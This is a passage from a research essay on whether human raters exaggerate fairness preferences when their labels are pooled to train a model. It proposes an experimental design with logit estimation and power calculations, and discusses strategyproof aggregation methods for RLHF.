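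A more direct test would have people set a rule that determines their own pay. In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) proposed such a test at Google. 1,000 crowdworkers would spend up to an hour transcribing handwriting and then vote on how to calculate everyone's bonus. The vote would determine the bonuses for half of them and would be hypothetical for the rest. A fast worker who voted for more equal bonuses might lose money in the first group but not in the second. The researchers expected hypothetical and actual preferences to differ, but the paper contains no results, so it isn't evidence of a gap in either direction.

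A rater who would gain from an unfair model gives up less by labeling fairly when she shares control of the model with others. This could make pooled labels fairer than private ones. If she wouldn't gain from an unfair model, she gives up nothing by labeling fairly in either setting, so the difference in control can't explain fairer pooled labels in this way.

### Voting for fairness when one vote rarely decides

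Economists usually assume that people vote to influence the result. In *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, Tyran and Wagner (2016) call voting expressive if people get satisfaction from the act itself. A rater could similarly enjoy choosing the fair output, whether or not her choice affects the model.

For example, a rater with a β of 0.3 might be labelling for a model that will divide 10 units between her and a stranger. She values (8, 2) at 6.2 and (5, 5) at 5, so an equal split would leave her 1.2 worse off. Choosing the fair label gives her satisfaction worth 0.3. If she alone trains the model, this doesn't make up for the loss, and she labels for (8, 2). But if she is one of five raters, and the model chooses the equal split with a probability equal to the share of raters who labelled for it, her label changes that probability by only a fifth. A fair label then lowers her expected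 value by 0.24, which is less than the 0.3 she gains from choosing it, so she labels for (5, 5). In a pool of 100, her expected loss would be 0.012.

Her pooled label misreports her preference, since she still wants the model to play (8, 2). But she isn't trying to offset the other raters, and her expectations about them don't affect her label.

They do matter if the developers take a majority vote, though in a different way from counterbalancing. Her vote then decides the result only if the other four raters split evenly.

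| Chance that each of the others votes for (5, 5), in her view | Chance that her vote decides | Expected cost of voting for (5, 5) | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 0.18 | (5, 5) |
| 50% | 38% | 0.45 | (8, 2) |
| 80% | 15% | 0.18 | (5, 5) |

A rater who votes for fairness because her vote is unlikely to matter does so whether she expects the other raters to be selfish or fair. A rater who wants to offset the others has no reason to overstate fairness if she expects them to be fair already.

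Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* that the option voters see as more ethical has a better chance of winning when the electorate is large, even if large and small electorates want the same things. They give two reasons. When a single vote is less likely to be decisive, each voter gives more weight to ethics and less to her own interests. The people who still vote are also increasingly those who get a lot of satisfaction from acting ethically. Their laboratory results were consistent with this theory.

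Both reasons could apply to raters who choose which comparisons to answer, since those who enjoy taking a moral stand might answer more of the comparisons about fairness. Only the first applies to raters who have to answer every comparison.

Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, tested the idea that people vote morally because it costs them little, and found evidence against it. Participants voted on a proposal to tax everyone in the experiment and donate the money. Those who didn't expect to affect the result could support the donation at almost no expected cost. If low cost explained moral voting, they should have been the most willing to vote yes, but the votes did not follow this pattern.

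Expressive voting was still common in Tyran's experiment. People's expectations seem to have affected how much satisfaction they got from voting morally rather than how much it cost them, perhaps because people enjoy supporting a good cause more when they think others support it too. A rater like that would get less satisfaction from a fair label if she expected the others to be selfish, so she might label less fairly, which is the opposite of what counterbalancing predicts.

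Other laboratory tests of expressive voting have also given mixed results. People chose more selfishly when Klockmann and colleagues pooled their choices, but this is only weak evidence against the theory. Pooling barely reduced the expected cost of a fair choice in that experiment, so the theory predicted only a small shift towards fairness, and a weaker sense of responsibility could easily have outweighed it.

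Expressive choice could plausibly explain fairer pooled labels if raters stand to gain from an unfair model. Most commercial raters don't, at least not in any way they could notice. They can enjoy choosing the fair output without giving anything up, whether their labels are private or pooled, so expressive choice predicts little difference between the two.

### Wanting a fair rule, or wanting to look fair

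In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about driverless cars that would have to choose between saving their passengers and saving a larger number of pedestrians. People approved of cars that would sacrifice the passengers to save more lives and wanted others to buy them, but they preferred their own car to protect its passengers.

These answers may be both honest and consistent with people's private choices, because a rule for everyone does more good than one person's conduct but may cost that person the same. Suppose a woman would pay a penny to have two strangers divide £10 equally instead of £8 to £2. In her own dictator game, she keeps £8, because an equal split would cost her £3. A model that imposes equal splits on her and on 1,000 pairs of strangers also costs her £3, but the strangers' equal splits are worth £10 to her. She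 can therefore sincerely want the model to be fairer than she is. Klockmann and colleagues' results for future pairs give some reason to doubt that people add up the effects on strangers in this way.

The same surveys suggest a limit to this explanation. Participants were happy for other people to ride in self-sacrificing cars but didn't want to have to ride in one themselves, and they disapproved of regulations that would force everyone to use them. A model trained on pooled labels may be more like the regulation than like other people's purchases, because the rater might use the model too. She may want a model to be fair when only others will use it, but to favour her when she will use it as well.

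The participants were also judging imagined accidents, and none of them had to pay for a car or ride in one, so some may have said what they thought a decent person would say. The gap between the car they endorsed and the car they wanted could reflect both a sincere preference for a general rule and a wish to look good.

Rustichini and Villeval (2014) expected people to compromise between money and reputation, so they designed an experiment that measured both judgements and actions. They argue that people evaluate someone's judgements and actions in light of each other. In the first of two sessions, participants said which divisions between two hypothetical players were fair or unfair in the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another.

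If they're right, the order of the tasks could affect a rater's labels. Someone who has just kept 8 out of 10 might look hypocritical if she then labelled (8, 2) as unfair. She could avoid this by approving of (8, 2), which would narrow the gap between her conduct and her labels. If she labels first, she can call (5, 5) better without having an earlier choice to defend, though she may then feel some pressure to give away more of her own money.

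We can't tell from Hufe and Weishaar's experiment how much raters care about looking fair. They worried that people would make hypothetical earnings more equal to please the researchers, but found no sign of this when they compared the two groups. However, neither group had to give up anything to look fair, and the averages would still have matched if both had exaggerated by the same amount. The researchers also varied six characteristics of each worker, partly to make it harder to work out which answer would look best, whereas a rater who compares (8, 2) with (5, 5) can easily see which looks fairer.

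Neither wanting a fair rule nor wanting to look fair clearly explains why pooled labels would be fairer than private ones. A rater who sincerely wants a fair rule will want it from both the model she trains alone and the one trained on pooled labels, if the two will make the same decisions for the same people. A rater who wants to impress the researchers has reason to label fairly in both conditions, because they can see her individual labels in each. She may care even more about her image when she trains a model alone, because anyone who sees that the model is unfair will know she trained it. That would make her private labels fairer than her pooled ones.

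### Answers without a settled preference

In all the explanations so far, the rater wants something, if only to make a good impression. But unstable answers could also make labels look fairer than raters' preferences, even if nobody is trying to exaggerate. Suppose 30 out of 100 raters prefer an equal split to (8, 2), and the other 70 prefer (8, 2). If a quarter of the answers are effectively random picks between the two options, with equal odds, about 35 labels will favour the equal split. If half are, about 40 will. If 70 raters preferred the equal split instead, the same randomness would make the labels look less fair than their preferences.

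Private and pooled labels could also differ if raters took less care when their answers mattered less. The best available evidence on this is indirect. Hufe and Weishaar's respondents spent almost the same time on each question whether or not a real worker's pay was at stake. But any one answer had very little effect on that worker's expected pay, so people who know they alone control a model might still be more careful.

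One week later, the researchers repeated three of the questions, and the two sets of answers had an average correlation of 0.56, similar to other surveys of economic preferences. At that correlation, people whose first answers were 20 points more selfish than average would be only about 11 points more selfish than average the second time, assuming that answers vary as much as before. If an experimenter picked out the people who kept the most in a dictator game and then looked at their labels, those people would seem to have become fairer even if their preferences hadn't changed. Only about 44% of the respondents returned for the second survey, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

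Ghafouri and colleagues found much larger inconsistencies in ratings of chatbots. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models, they identified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. Another 14 involved content that a person could reasonably judge by different standards. In one of these, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

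A choice between (8, 2) and (5, 5) is more like the second example. A rater may think about who needs the money on one occasion and about who had the right to decide on another, so her answer could change even if she takes the question seriously both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that such inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous questions consistently, which counts against the simpler explanation of inattention. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were, so a company couldn't easily screen out unreliable raters in advance.

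Removing inconsistent raters afterwards can also skew the labels. In the harm ratings where removing them flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts, the more consistent annotators had rated prompts as more harmful. The researchers take this to mean that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale could explain part of the relationship, because someone who gives every alarming prompt the maximum score is perfectly consistent and also rates harm very highly. With fairness, a strict egalitarian and a completely selfish rater would both be consistent, while someone whose ideal split is (6, 4) might waver between (8, 2) and (5, 5). Filtering for consistency could therefore remove moderate raters and keep extreme ones.

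People can also seem inconsistent because researchers have measured the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted from an AI with how they rated 29,347 responses. Before talking to the models, participants had rated the importance of seven attributes, which included safety, creativity and helpfulness but not fairness.

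The researchers first measured each attribute by features of the text, such as cautious phrases as a sign of safety. On average, people who said an attribute was important to them didn't clearly reward these features more than other people did. The researchers then measured each attribute by other participants' opinions of how well each model did on it. By this measure, people tended to favour models that were strong on what they said they valued. From the first measure alone, people's stated priorities would have seemed to have little to do with their ratings.

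The same problem could arise when researchers compare what raters say about fairness with how they label. A rater who says she values fairness may mean that people should get what they have earned. If the researchers count only equal splits as fair, her labels will seem to contradict what she said, though they may match what she meant.

Labels can also reflect a preference for longer responses, which raters never said they wanted. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, ratings were about 5.6 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length, a stronger association than for any of the features meant to capture the seven attributes. If a chatbot explains an equal split at greater length than an unequal one, some raters may prefer the longer explanation and appear to prefer the equal split. A dictator game with two pairs of numbers has no explanations to compare, so the same people would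 seem less fair there.

Even so, a rater whose labels vary may have a real preference. Chen and colleagues found evidence that people differ consistently in how much they care about length. But when they estimated each person's preferences separately from two random halves of her conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. The median participant had only six conversations, and the researchers' simulations showed that correlations near zero are expected with so little data, even when people really do differ. A fairness experiment that collected only a few labels from each rater could have the same problem.

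## How can an experiment detect misreporting caused by pooling?

To detect misreporting, an experiment needs enough labels from each rater to estimate what she wants, and a comparison in which counterbalancing would produce different labels than the other explanations would. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 changed raters' beliefs or instructions and show how to build parts of one.

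### A model that divides money for real

Each rater labels 20 pairs of divisions between Person A and Person B, choosing the division she wants a model to pick. She knows that she will be Person A and another participant will be Person B. A simple program estimates an α and a β from her labels, then chooses between two divisions in a new pair. The researchers pay both people according to that choice. The researchers pay nothing for the labels themselves, so a rater gives up no money on a label when she exaggerates, unlike the dictators in the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues.

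In the private condition, the program uses only the rater's own estimates. In the pooled condition, it averages them with those of four raters from an earlier session. The researchers have already paid those four, and her model makes no decisions for them. So in both conditions, the model makes one choice, for the same two people and with the same stakes. The rater has to train a model in the private condition too, because Treiman and colleagues found that people choose differently when they know they are training an AI.

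The instructions also have to explain the averaging, since a rater who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether exaggerating would help. They could say that the program scores each rater on how much she would want A to give up to narrow the gap with B, and then acts on the average score. The researchers can ask a few questions to check that she has understood. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants whether the decision-maker had been a human or a language model, and how much money there was to split. Here, the researchers would ask whose labels trained the model.

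A simpler rule wouldn't work, because it would give raters no reason to misreport. If the model chose only between (8, 2) and (5, 5), with probabilities equal to their shares of the labels, a rater who wanted (8, 2) could only hurt herself by labelling for (5, 5), whatever the others did.

### Selfish and generous groups

The second factor is whether the other four raters are selfish or generous. The researchers sort earlier raters by their estimated β and form groups of four whose average β is either low or high, say 0.1 or 0.6. They then show each new rater how the four raters in her group labelled ten pairs. This is truthful as long as the instructions don't claim that the groups are random.

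A rater whose β is 0.4 prefers (8, 2) to (5, 5), because preferring (5, 5) requires a β above 0.5. But she prefers (8, 7) to (9.5, 2.5), because A gives up only a third of a unit for each unit B gains, which lowers the threshold to 0.25.

If she labels honestly in the selfish group, the average β is 0.16 and the model would choose (9.5, 2.5). If she labels like someone with a β of 1, the highest the program allows, the average rises to 0.28 and the model would choose (8, 7). In the generous group, the average is 0.56 if she labels honestly, and the model would choose (5, 5). She can lower that average to 0.48 by labelling like someone with a β of 0, and the model would then choose (8, 2).

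| Whose labels train the model | Her label for (8, 2) or (5, 5) | Her label for (9.5, 2.5) or (8, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hers alone | (8, 2) | (8, 7) |
| Hers and a selfish group's | (5, 5) | (8, 7) |
| Hers and a generous group's | (8, 2) | (9.5, 2.5) |

For this rater, each pair can reveal exaggeration in only one direction. Researchers who used only (8, 2) and (5, 5) would conclude that she ignores generous groups.

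Raters in the private condition also see the labels of a selfish or generous group, with a note that those labels won't train their model. They see these labels because reading about other people can change what someone wants. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, a study by Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, indicates that people can learn to dislike inequality from others' preferences. If only the pooled raters read about a group, researchers could mistake a change in their preferences for strategic misreporting.

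### Do the descriptions change what raters expect?

The researchers then ask each rater to predict how her group labelled the ten pairs she hasn't seen, and pay her for accuracy. The group has already labelled them, so her own labels can't make her prediction come true.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid for predictions in a similar way. They had 300 Americans make choices in nine economic problems, including dictator games, and then predict what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. Another 300 predicted other participants' choices. Each prediction within 10% of the true average earned 10 cents. People tended to predict what they had chosen themselves, about as strongly for other people as for the AI. Because of this projection, an experimenter who only correlated raters' beliefs with their labels would have trouble telling whether the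 raters were labeling strategically, so the researchers should assign the groups at random.

A fixed margin of error would be better than a proportional one for scoring predictions of labels. With a 10% margin, a guess about a true value of 20 has to fall between 18 and 22, while a guess about 80 can fall between 72 and 88, so an unsure rater could earn more by guessing high. A margin of five percentage points for every label removes this incentive.

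Asking raters for predictions before they label can change their labels, because the question draws attention to the other raters and hints at what the researchers are studying. If the question comes afterwards, a rater may adjust her prediction to justify her labels. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) asked players about their group after two contribution games, and the median guess was 40.8 against an actual median of 41.0. But the players had received feedback on their group's behaviour, so their guesses don't show what they expected at the start. The researchers can test whether asking first changes labels by asking half the raters before they label and half afterwards, then comparing the two groups' labels.

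The same study asked players what they thought others expected of them, and the median answer was higher, at 45.6. A fairness experiment should include both questions, because a rater may label selfishly if she thinks her group expects it, even if she has no interest in offsetting other raters' labels.

Two earlier experiments suggest how strongly researchers can change raters' beliefs and how much that affects their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) had people compare 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car, with faster driving in one video and more cautious driving in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. People who had seen the crash chose more cautious driving than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).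 The effect was small. In a random pair of people, one from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw neither video, so a fairness experiment is more likely to find an effect by comparing a description of a selfish group with one of a generous group than by comparing either with no description.

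In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang measured how much of an instruction's effect came from the belief it changed. Their 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf across maps full of holes. The instructions described the ground as either stable or slippery, and participants rated the risk of slipping before and after reading them. Participants then gave feedback on routes by comparing, correcting or blocking them. Calculated from the published coefficients, the measured belief's share of the instructions' effect was about 56% on grassy maps and 33% on icy ones.

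The rest may have come from beliefs that the rating didn't capture, or from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to avoid the second problem by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose, but the warning began "BE CAREFUL!", which is close to an instruction. The 56% and 33% are also uncertain because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, and cautious people may both expect more slips and prefer safer routes.

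The same analysis yields a more specific prediction for fairness labels. A rater who comes to expect more selfishness from other raters should label more fairly in the pooled condition if she is counterbalancing, but that belief gives her no reason to do so in the private condition.

### Estimating α and β with a logit model

Raters don't always choose the option with the higher utility, so the researchers need a model that allows for mistakes. A logit model makes the fairer option more likely the more utility it offers:

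P(fairer option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · [U(fairer option) − U(other option)]))

Here U is Fehr and Schmidt's utility for Person A, and λ measures how consistently the rater follows it. If λ is 0, she picks at random. The difference in utility is −3 + 6β for (5, 5) against (8, 2), and −1.5 + 6β for (8, 7) against (9.5, 2.5).

The researchers can estimate λ, α and β with ordinary logit software. For each pair, they calculate how much the fairer option changes A's payoff, her disadvantage and her advantage. The coefficient on the change in payoff is λ. To get α and β, they divide the other two coefficients by λ and reverse the signs. For example, if the three coefficients are 1, −0.4 and −0.3, then λ is 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.3.

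Pairs in which A is ahead can't be used to measure α. One of Epper and Mitrouchev's tasks can, because the participant is always behind. Its options run from £4.20 for the participant and £4.80 for the other person to about £4.60 and £6.80. Someone who chooses the first option over the last gives up about 40p to be 60p behind instead of £2.20, which requires an α above 0.25.

The pairs also have to differ in how much fairness costs. Otherwise, researchers could confuse a rater who exaggerates with one who has stopped paying attention:

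| Rater | Chooses (5, 5) over (8, 2) | Chooses (8, 7) over (9.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3, λ = 1 | 23% | 57% |
| β = 0.45, λ = 1 (labels more fairly) | 43% | 77% |
| β = 0.3, λ = 0.25 (labels less carefully) | 43% | 52% |

Greater fairness and greater carelessness both raise the share of fair labels from 23% to 43% on the first pair, but they move it in opposite directions on the second.

Twenty labels give only a rough estimate for one person. If she chooses the fairer option every time, the best-fitting β has no upper limit, which is one reason for the program to stop at 1. To test for counterbalancing, the researchers should combine all the labels in each condition, while allowing for the fact that labels from the same person tend to agree. They can then let β vary with the two factors:

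β = b₀ + b₁ · Pooled + b₂ · Selfish + b₃ · Pooled · Selfish

"Pooled" is 1 in the pooled condition and 0 otherwise, and "Selfish" is 1 if the group is selfish and 0 otherwise. The test for counterbalancing is whether b₃ is above zero. The researchers should let α and λ vary in the same way. In the pooled condition, β describes how a rater labels, which may differ from what she wants.

### Why the test is an interaction

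The coefficient b₃ measures an interaction, meaning how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Suppose that half of all private labels would be fair if raters read nothing about anyone. Reading about a group moves labels 2 percentage points towards that group's. A weaker sense of responsibility lowers all pooled labels by 6 points, and counterbalancing moves them by 10 points away from the group's. The result would be:

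| Group | Private, fair labels | Pooled, fair labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 48% | 52% |
| Generous | 52% | 36% |

On average, pooling lowers the share of fair labels from 50% to 44%. Researchers who looked only at this average would miss the counterbalancing and conclude that pooling makes people more selfish. Comparing only the two pooled groups would give a gap of 16 points, which understates the counterbalancing because reading about the groups shifted labels in the opposite direction. The interaction is the effect of pooling with a selfish group minus its effect with a generous one, or 4 − (−16) = 20 points. This captures the full effect of counterbalancing, which is 10 points in each direction.

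The main explanations predict different effects of pooling, compared with private labels from raters who saw the same group:

| Explanation | Selfish group | Generous group | If the program uses a median or a random rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | Fairer | Less fair | Effect disappears |
| Diffused responsibility | Less fair | Less fair | Effect remains |
| Expressive choice | Fairer | Fairer | Effect remains |
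| Conditional cooperation | Less fair | Fairer or no change | Effect remains |

Conditional cooperators might respond to the description just as strongly when they train a model alone. Both private and pooled labels would then be less fair with a selfish group, and comparing them would show no effect of pooling.

An interaction in percentages can appear without counterbalancing, because labels that are already mostly fair have little room to become fairer. Suppose private labels are 50% fair among raters who read about a selfish group and 80% fair among those who read about a generous one. If expressive choice raises the log-odds of a fair label by 0.5 in both groups, the shares become 62% and 87%. The gains are about 12 and 7 points, an interaction of 5 points with no counterbalancing. The logit model helps because it compares the groups in log-odds, where the two effects are equal. The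 evidence for counterbalancing would also be more convincing if pooling made labels less fair in the generous group, because expressive choice can't explain that.

The random-dictator rule in the last column of the predictions offers a stricter test. The computer draws one of the five raters and uses only her labels. A rater who exaggerates gains nothing if the computer draws someone else, and gets a model she doesn't want if it draws her. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a strategyproof rule. Each rater has a one-in-five chance of deciding everything, whereas with the mean she always has a fifth of the influence. Her labels therefore count about as much on average under both rules, but only the mean rewards counterbalancing. She may still feel more responsible under the random rule, since hers could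 be the only labels that matter.

A median rule would use the middle of the five estimated βs. The same paper describes a related method, the Median-of-MLEs, as approximately strategyproof. (An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the value that makes a rater's labels most probable.) The random rule is probably the better control because it is easier to explain and because Puppe and Rollmann found a lot of misreporting under a median.

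Finally, some raters should label for a pool without any description of the others. The selfish and generous groups show whether raters would counterbalance if they held a certain belief, but only raters who have to guess can show how often people hold that belief.

### How many raters it takes

Suppose 50% of labels are fair in one condition and 60% in another, and each rater contributes one label. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each condition is

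n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.5 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

An interaction compares four percentages, each with its own sampling error, so detecting a 10-point interaction takes about twice as many raters per condition as detecting a 10-point difference between two percentages. That is 770 per condition, or 3,080 across four conditions. If counterbalancing raises fair labels by 10 points in one group and lowers them by 10 in the other, the interaction is 20 points, and about 193 raters per condition are enough. Adding a random-dictator rule, with its own selfish and generous groups, brings the number of conditions to six, and detecting a 10-point interaction then takes 4,620 raters.

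Samples of this size are feasible. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people through Prolific for four conditions and analysed 2,610 of them. A fairness experiment with that many participants could detect an interaction of about 11 points.

How many people researchers need to recruit depends on how many they exclude. Dandekar and colleagues kept only 146 of 259, partly because they required people to prefer good driving to a crash or to running a red light, and to be extremely confident about it. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit almost 5,500 people to keep 3,080, compared with about 3,300 at the rate in the warning-label study. A fairness experiment has no outcome that everyone should dislike as they would a crash, and excluding people for their preferences would distort the results. It is safer to screen raters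 on whether they understand the instructions, before assigning them to a condition.

Money is a bigger constraint. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that people behaved differently when £5 was real, but not when £1 was real or when they had a one-in-ten chance of £5. At 50p per unit, a division of 10 units costs £5, so 3,080 raters would cost at least £15,400 plus participation fees.

Collecting more labels from each rater has a limited benefit. If any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, and the effect is the same for every pair, collecting 20 labels from each rater reduces the number of raters needed per condition from 770 to about 404. No number of extra labels could reduce it below 385.

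This is also a reason for caution about *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues. They tested ways of changing how people compare routes on a map, and some of their experiments had only nine or ten people per condition. Their statistical tests compare individual labels. If nine people each label 50 pairs, with the same correlation of 0.5, their 450 labels carry about as much information as one label from each of 18 people.

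### Order effects, experimenter demand and disbelief

An experiment needs far fewer people if each rater labels in both the private and the pooled condition. If a rater's two answers have a correlation of 0.5, 770 raters would give an estimate as precise as 3,080 raters split between the conditions. But a rater's first answers may affect her second ones. Treiman and colleagues' participants kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended. A rater who remembers her private labels may also repeat them. In Shaheen and colleagues' experiment, people's feedback was 0.17 standard deviations more cautious in the first game than in the third, but only on icy maps.

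Researchers can check for such effects by running an experiment in both forms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, after learning what proportion of the next batch was cancerous. In one version, 39 students each worked through 21 batches covering three different proportions. In another, the researchers randomly assigned people to a high or a low proportion. A fairness experiment could combine these approaches by having everyone label in both conditions, in random order, and basing the main test only on the first set of labels. If the order doesn't matter, the researchers can use the second set as well. They should measure each rater's own choices in a separate session, perhaps a week earlier, so that the choices and labels are less likely to influence each other.

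Raters may also try to produce the result they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. A rater who reads that her group is "selfish" can easily guess that the researchers want her to make up for it. So the instructions should avoid words such as "selfish" and "fair" and just show the group's labels. Each rater should see only one group, so that she doesn't know what the researchers are comparing it with.

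The labelling question also needs to be the same in every condition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some participants "Which path do you prefer?" and others which path had better immediate outcomes. The second wording made people significantly more likely to judge paths by the rewards along the way. In a later experiment, a question intended to encourage one way of judging paths significantly encouraged a different one. Researchers should therefore test their wording in a pilot, even if its meaning seems obvious.

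Some raters won't believe that a model is learning from their labels, or that the other raters exist. If 10% of raters disbelieve the instructions and so don't respond to pooling, a 10-point interaction shrinks to 9 points, and the experiment needs about 950 raters per condition instead of 770.

Participants may not believe what an experiment tells them, even when it is true. *Label Over Logic* (2026) reports that some participants suspected AI involvement in comments labelled as human because the comments seemed too polished, while others thought AI-labelled comments were human because they contained typos. Raters might also doubt that real people produced a group's labels if the labels were perfectly consistent. Showing the group's actual labels, including the inconsistencies, may be more convincing than a tidy summary. Researchers can ask about disbelief at the end, but they shouldn't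 drop doubters from the main analysis. A description of a very selfish group may be harder to believe than one of a generous group, in which case dropping doubters would leave different kinds of people in the two conditions.

### From money to text

Commercial raters usually compare pieces of writing, so a result from money divisions may not apply to their work. The researchers could test this by running the same conditions with chatbot replies. In each comparison, a user asks how to divide money with a partner, and one reply recommends (8, 2) while the other recommends (5, 5). After training, the researchers carry out the model's advice. The two replies should be equally long and equally well argued, so that they differ only in the division they recommend.

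Even people who counterbalance with numbers might not do so with text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes for a delivery van, then had them judge routes for a spaceship on a different map. People who had learned to add up the rewards along a route continued to do so. Those who had learned the harder method, working out how far a route fell short of the best possible one, judged the new routes no differently from untrained people. This second group also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Counterbalancing also requires estimating how much one label will move a model, which is harder when the options are paragraphs.

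Raters may also have less stable preferences about text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues propose placing each response on a spectrum from no opinion to a genuine preference. Repeating some pairs would help place responses on this spectrum and distinguish unstable answers from deliberate exaggeration.

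Random answers would also make counterbalancing harder to detect. If a third of text labels were random picks, a 10-point interaction would shrink to less than 7 points, and the researchers would need about 1,730 raters in each condition instead of 770.

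## What would misreporting do to a trained model, and which collection methods reduce it?

Misreporting matters more the further a few exaggerated labels can move a model. For example, ten raters might have ideal fairness weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with two raters at each value. If they all report honestly and the developers take the mean, the model has a weight of 0.30 and gives a stranger 1.50 out of 10. But if both raters at 0.5 and one at 0.4 expect everyone else to be honest, each does best by reporting 1. Their three reports raise the model's weight to 0.46, and the stranger gets 2.30.

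The rater at 0.4 has pushed the weight past her own ideal. If she had reported honestly, the other two exaggerators would have brought it to exactly 0.40. Even so, all four raters at 0.4 and 0.5 end up closer to their ideals than they would have with honest labels, and the other six end up further away. Anyone who read the labels as a survey would also wrongly conclude that three of the ten raters want strict equality, when none of them does.

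| Whose report sets the weight | Who exaggerates | Model's weight | Average distance from raters' ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's (mean) | Nobody | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Everyone's (mean) | Three raters | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| The middle one (median) | Nobody, or the same three | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One drawn at random | Nobody | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.16 |

The median seems to have no drawback in this example, but only because the raters' ideals are symmetric. If six raters had an ideal of 0.1 and four had an ideal of 0.5, the mean of honest reports would be 0.26 and the median would be 0.1, so the four fairer raters would have no influence on the result. Whether that makes the median worse depends on how bad it is to land far from some raters' ideals. The median minimises the average distance from the ideals, while the mean of honest reports minimises the average squared distance, which gives large distances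 more weight.

### A training method for strategic raters

Raters might care about many features of a language model's output, and they mostly compare outputs instead of reporting numbers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the idea of a median to this setting. It assumes that each rater attaches a weight to each feature and values an output at the weighted sum. An honest rater labels according to her true weights, with some random error, while a dishonest one picks false weights and labels as if they were hers. On average, dishonesty gains her nothing under a strategyproof method and only a little under an approximately strategyproof one.

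The researchers use an example with two raters and two outputs to show that an existing method is not strategyproof. The outputs' features are abstract, but we can read them as money for a user and money for a stranger. Output A gives the user and the stranger 0.5 each, and output B gives the user 0.75 and the stranger nothing. One rater cares only about the user's money and the other only about the stranger's. If both raters report honestly, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so a method that maximises total value trains the model to choose A.

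Suppose the first rater labels as if she disliked the stranger's gains as much as she likes the user's. Her apparent value for A falls to 0, so B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second rater gets nothing. If B gave the 0.75 to the stranger instead, the second rater could get B chosen by pretending to dislike the user's gains.

A single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. In the researchers' example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and claims to care a great deal about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. Because the others have no view on that feature, their labels don't offset her claim. This could happen with fairness if, for example, the fairest replies in a dataset also tended to use bullet points. A rater could then promote fair replies by pretending to strongly prefer bullet points.

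Preventing such manipulation can also make the model much less valuable to the raters. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can produce a model whose total value to them is only 1/k that of the best one. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two outputs. Suppose the method follows one rater out of ten, who values output B at 1 and output A at 0.99. The other nine value A at 1 and B at 0. The model chooses B, for a total value of 1, although A would have been worth 9.99. If the method can choose only between two fixed outputs, both may be nearly worthless to everybody.

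This is a worst case, and raters who roughly agree would lose much less. The researchers also show how to do better by restricting what raters can want and what models can do. They call their method the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). It works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own labels.
2. Mark out a range of weights around each estimate that could plausibly have produced those labels.
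3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Doing this for every plausible combination gives a range of possible medians.
4. Value each possible model by whichever of these medians makes it look worst, and choose the model with the highest value.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because errors in the estimates can shift the median in ways that a rater might exploit. The limit on what she can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels she gives, so four times as many labels cut it in half. The limit also depends on whether her comparisons cover the full range of things a model might do, including things nobody wants, since false labels might push the model toward them. She can't narrow that coverage herself, because the developers choose which pairs she sees.

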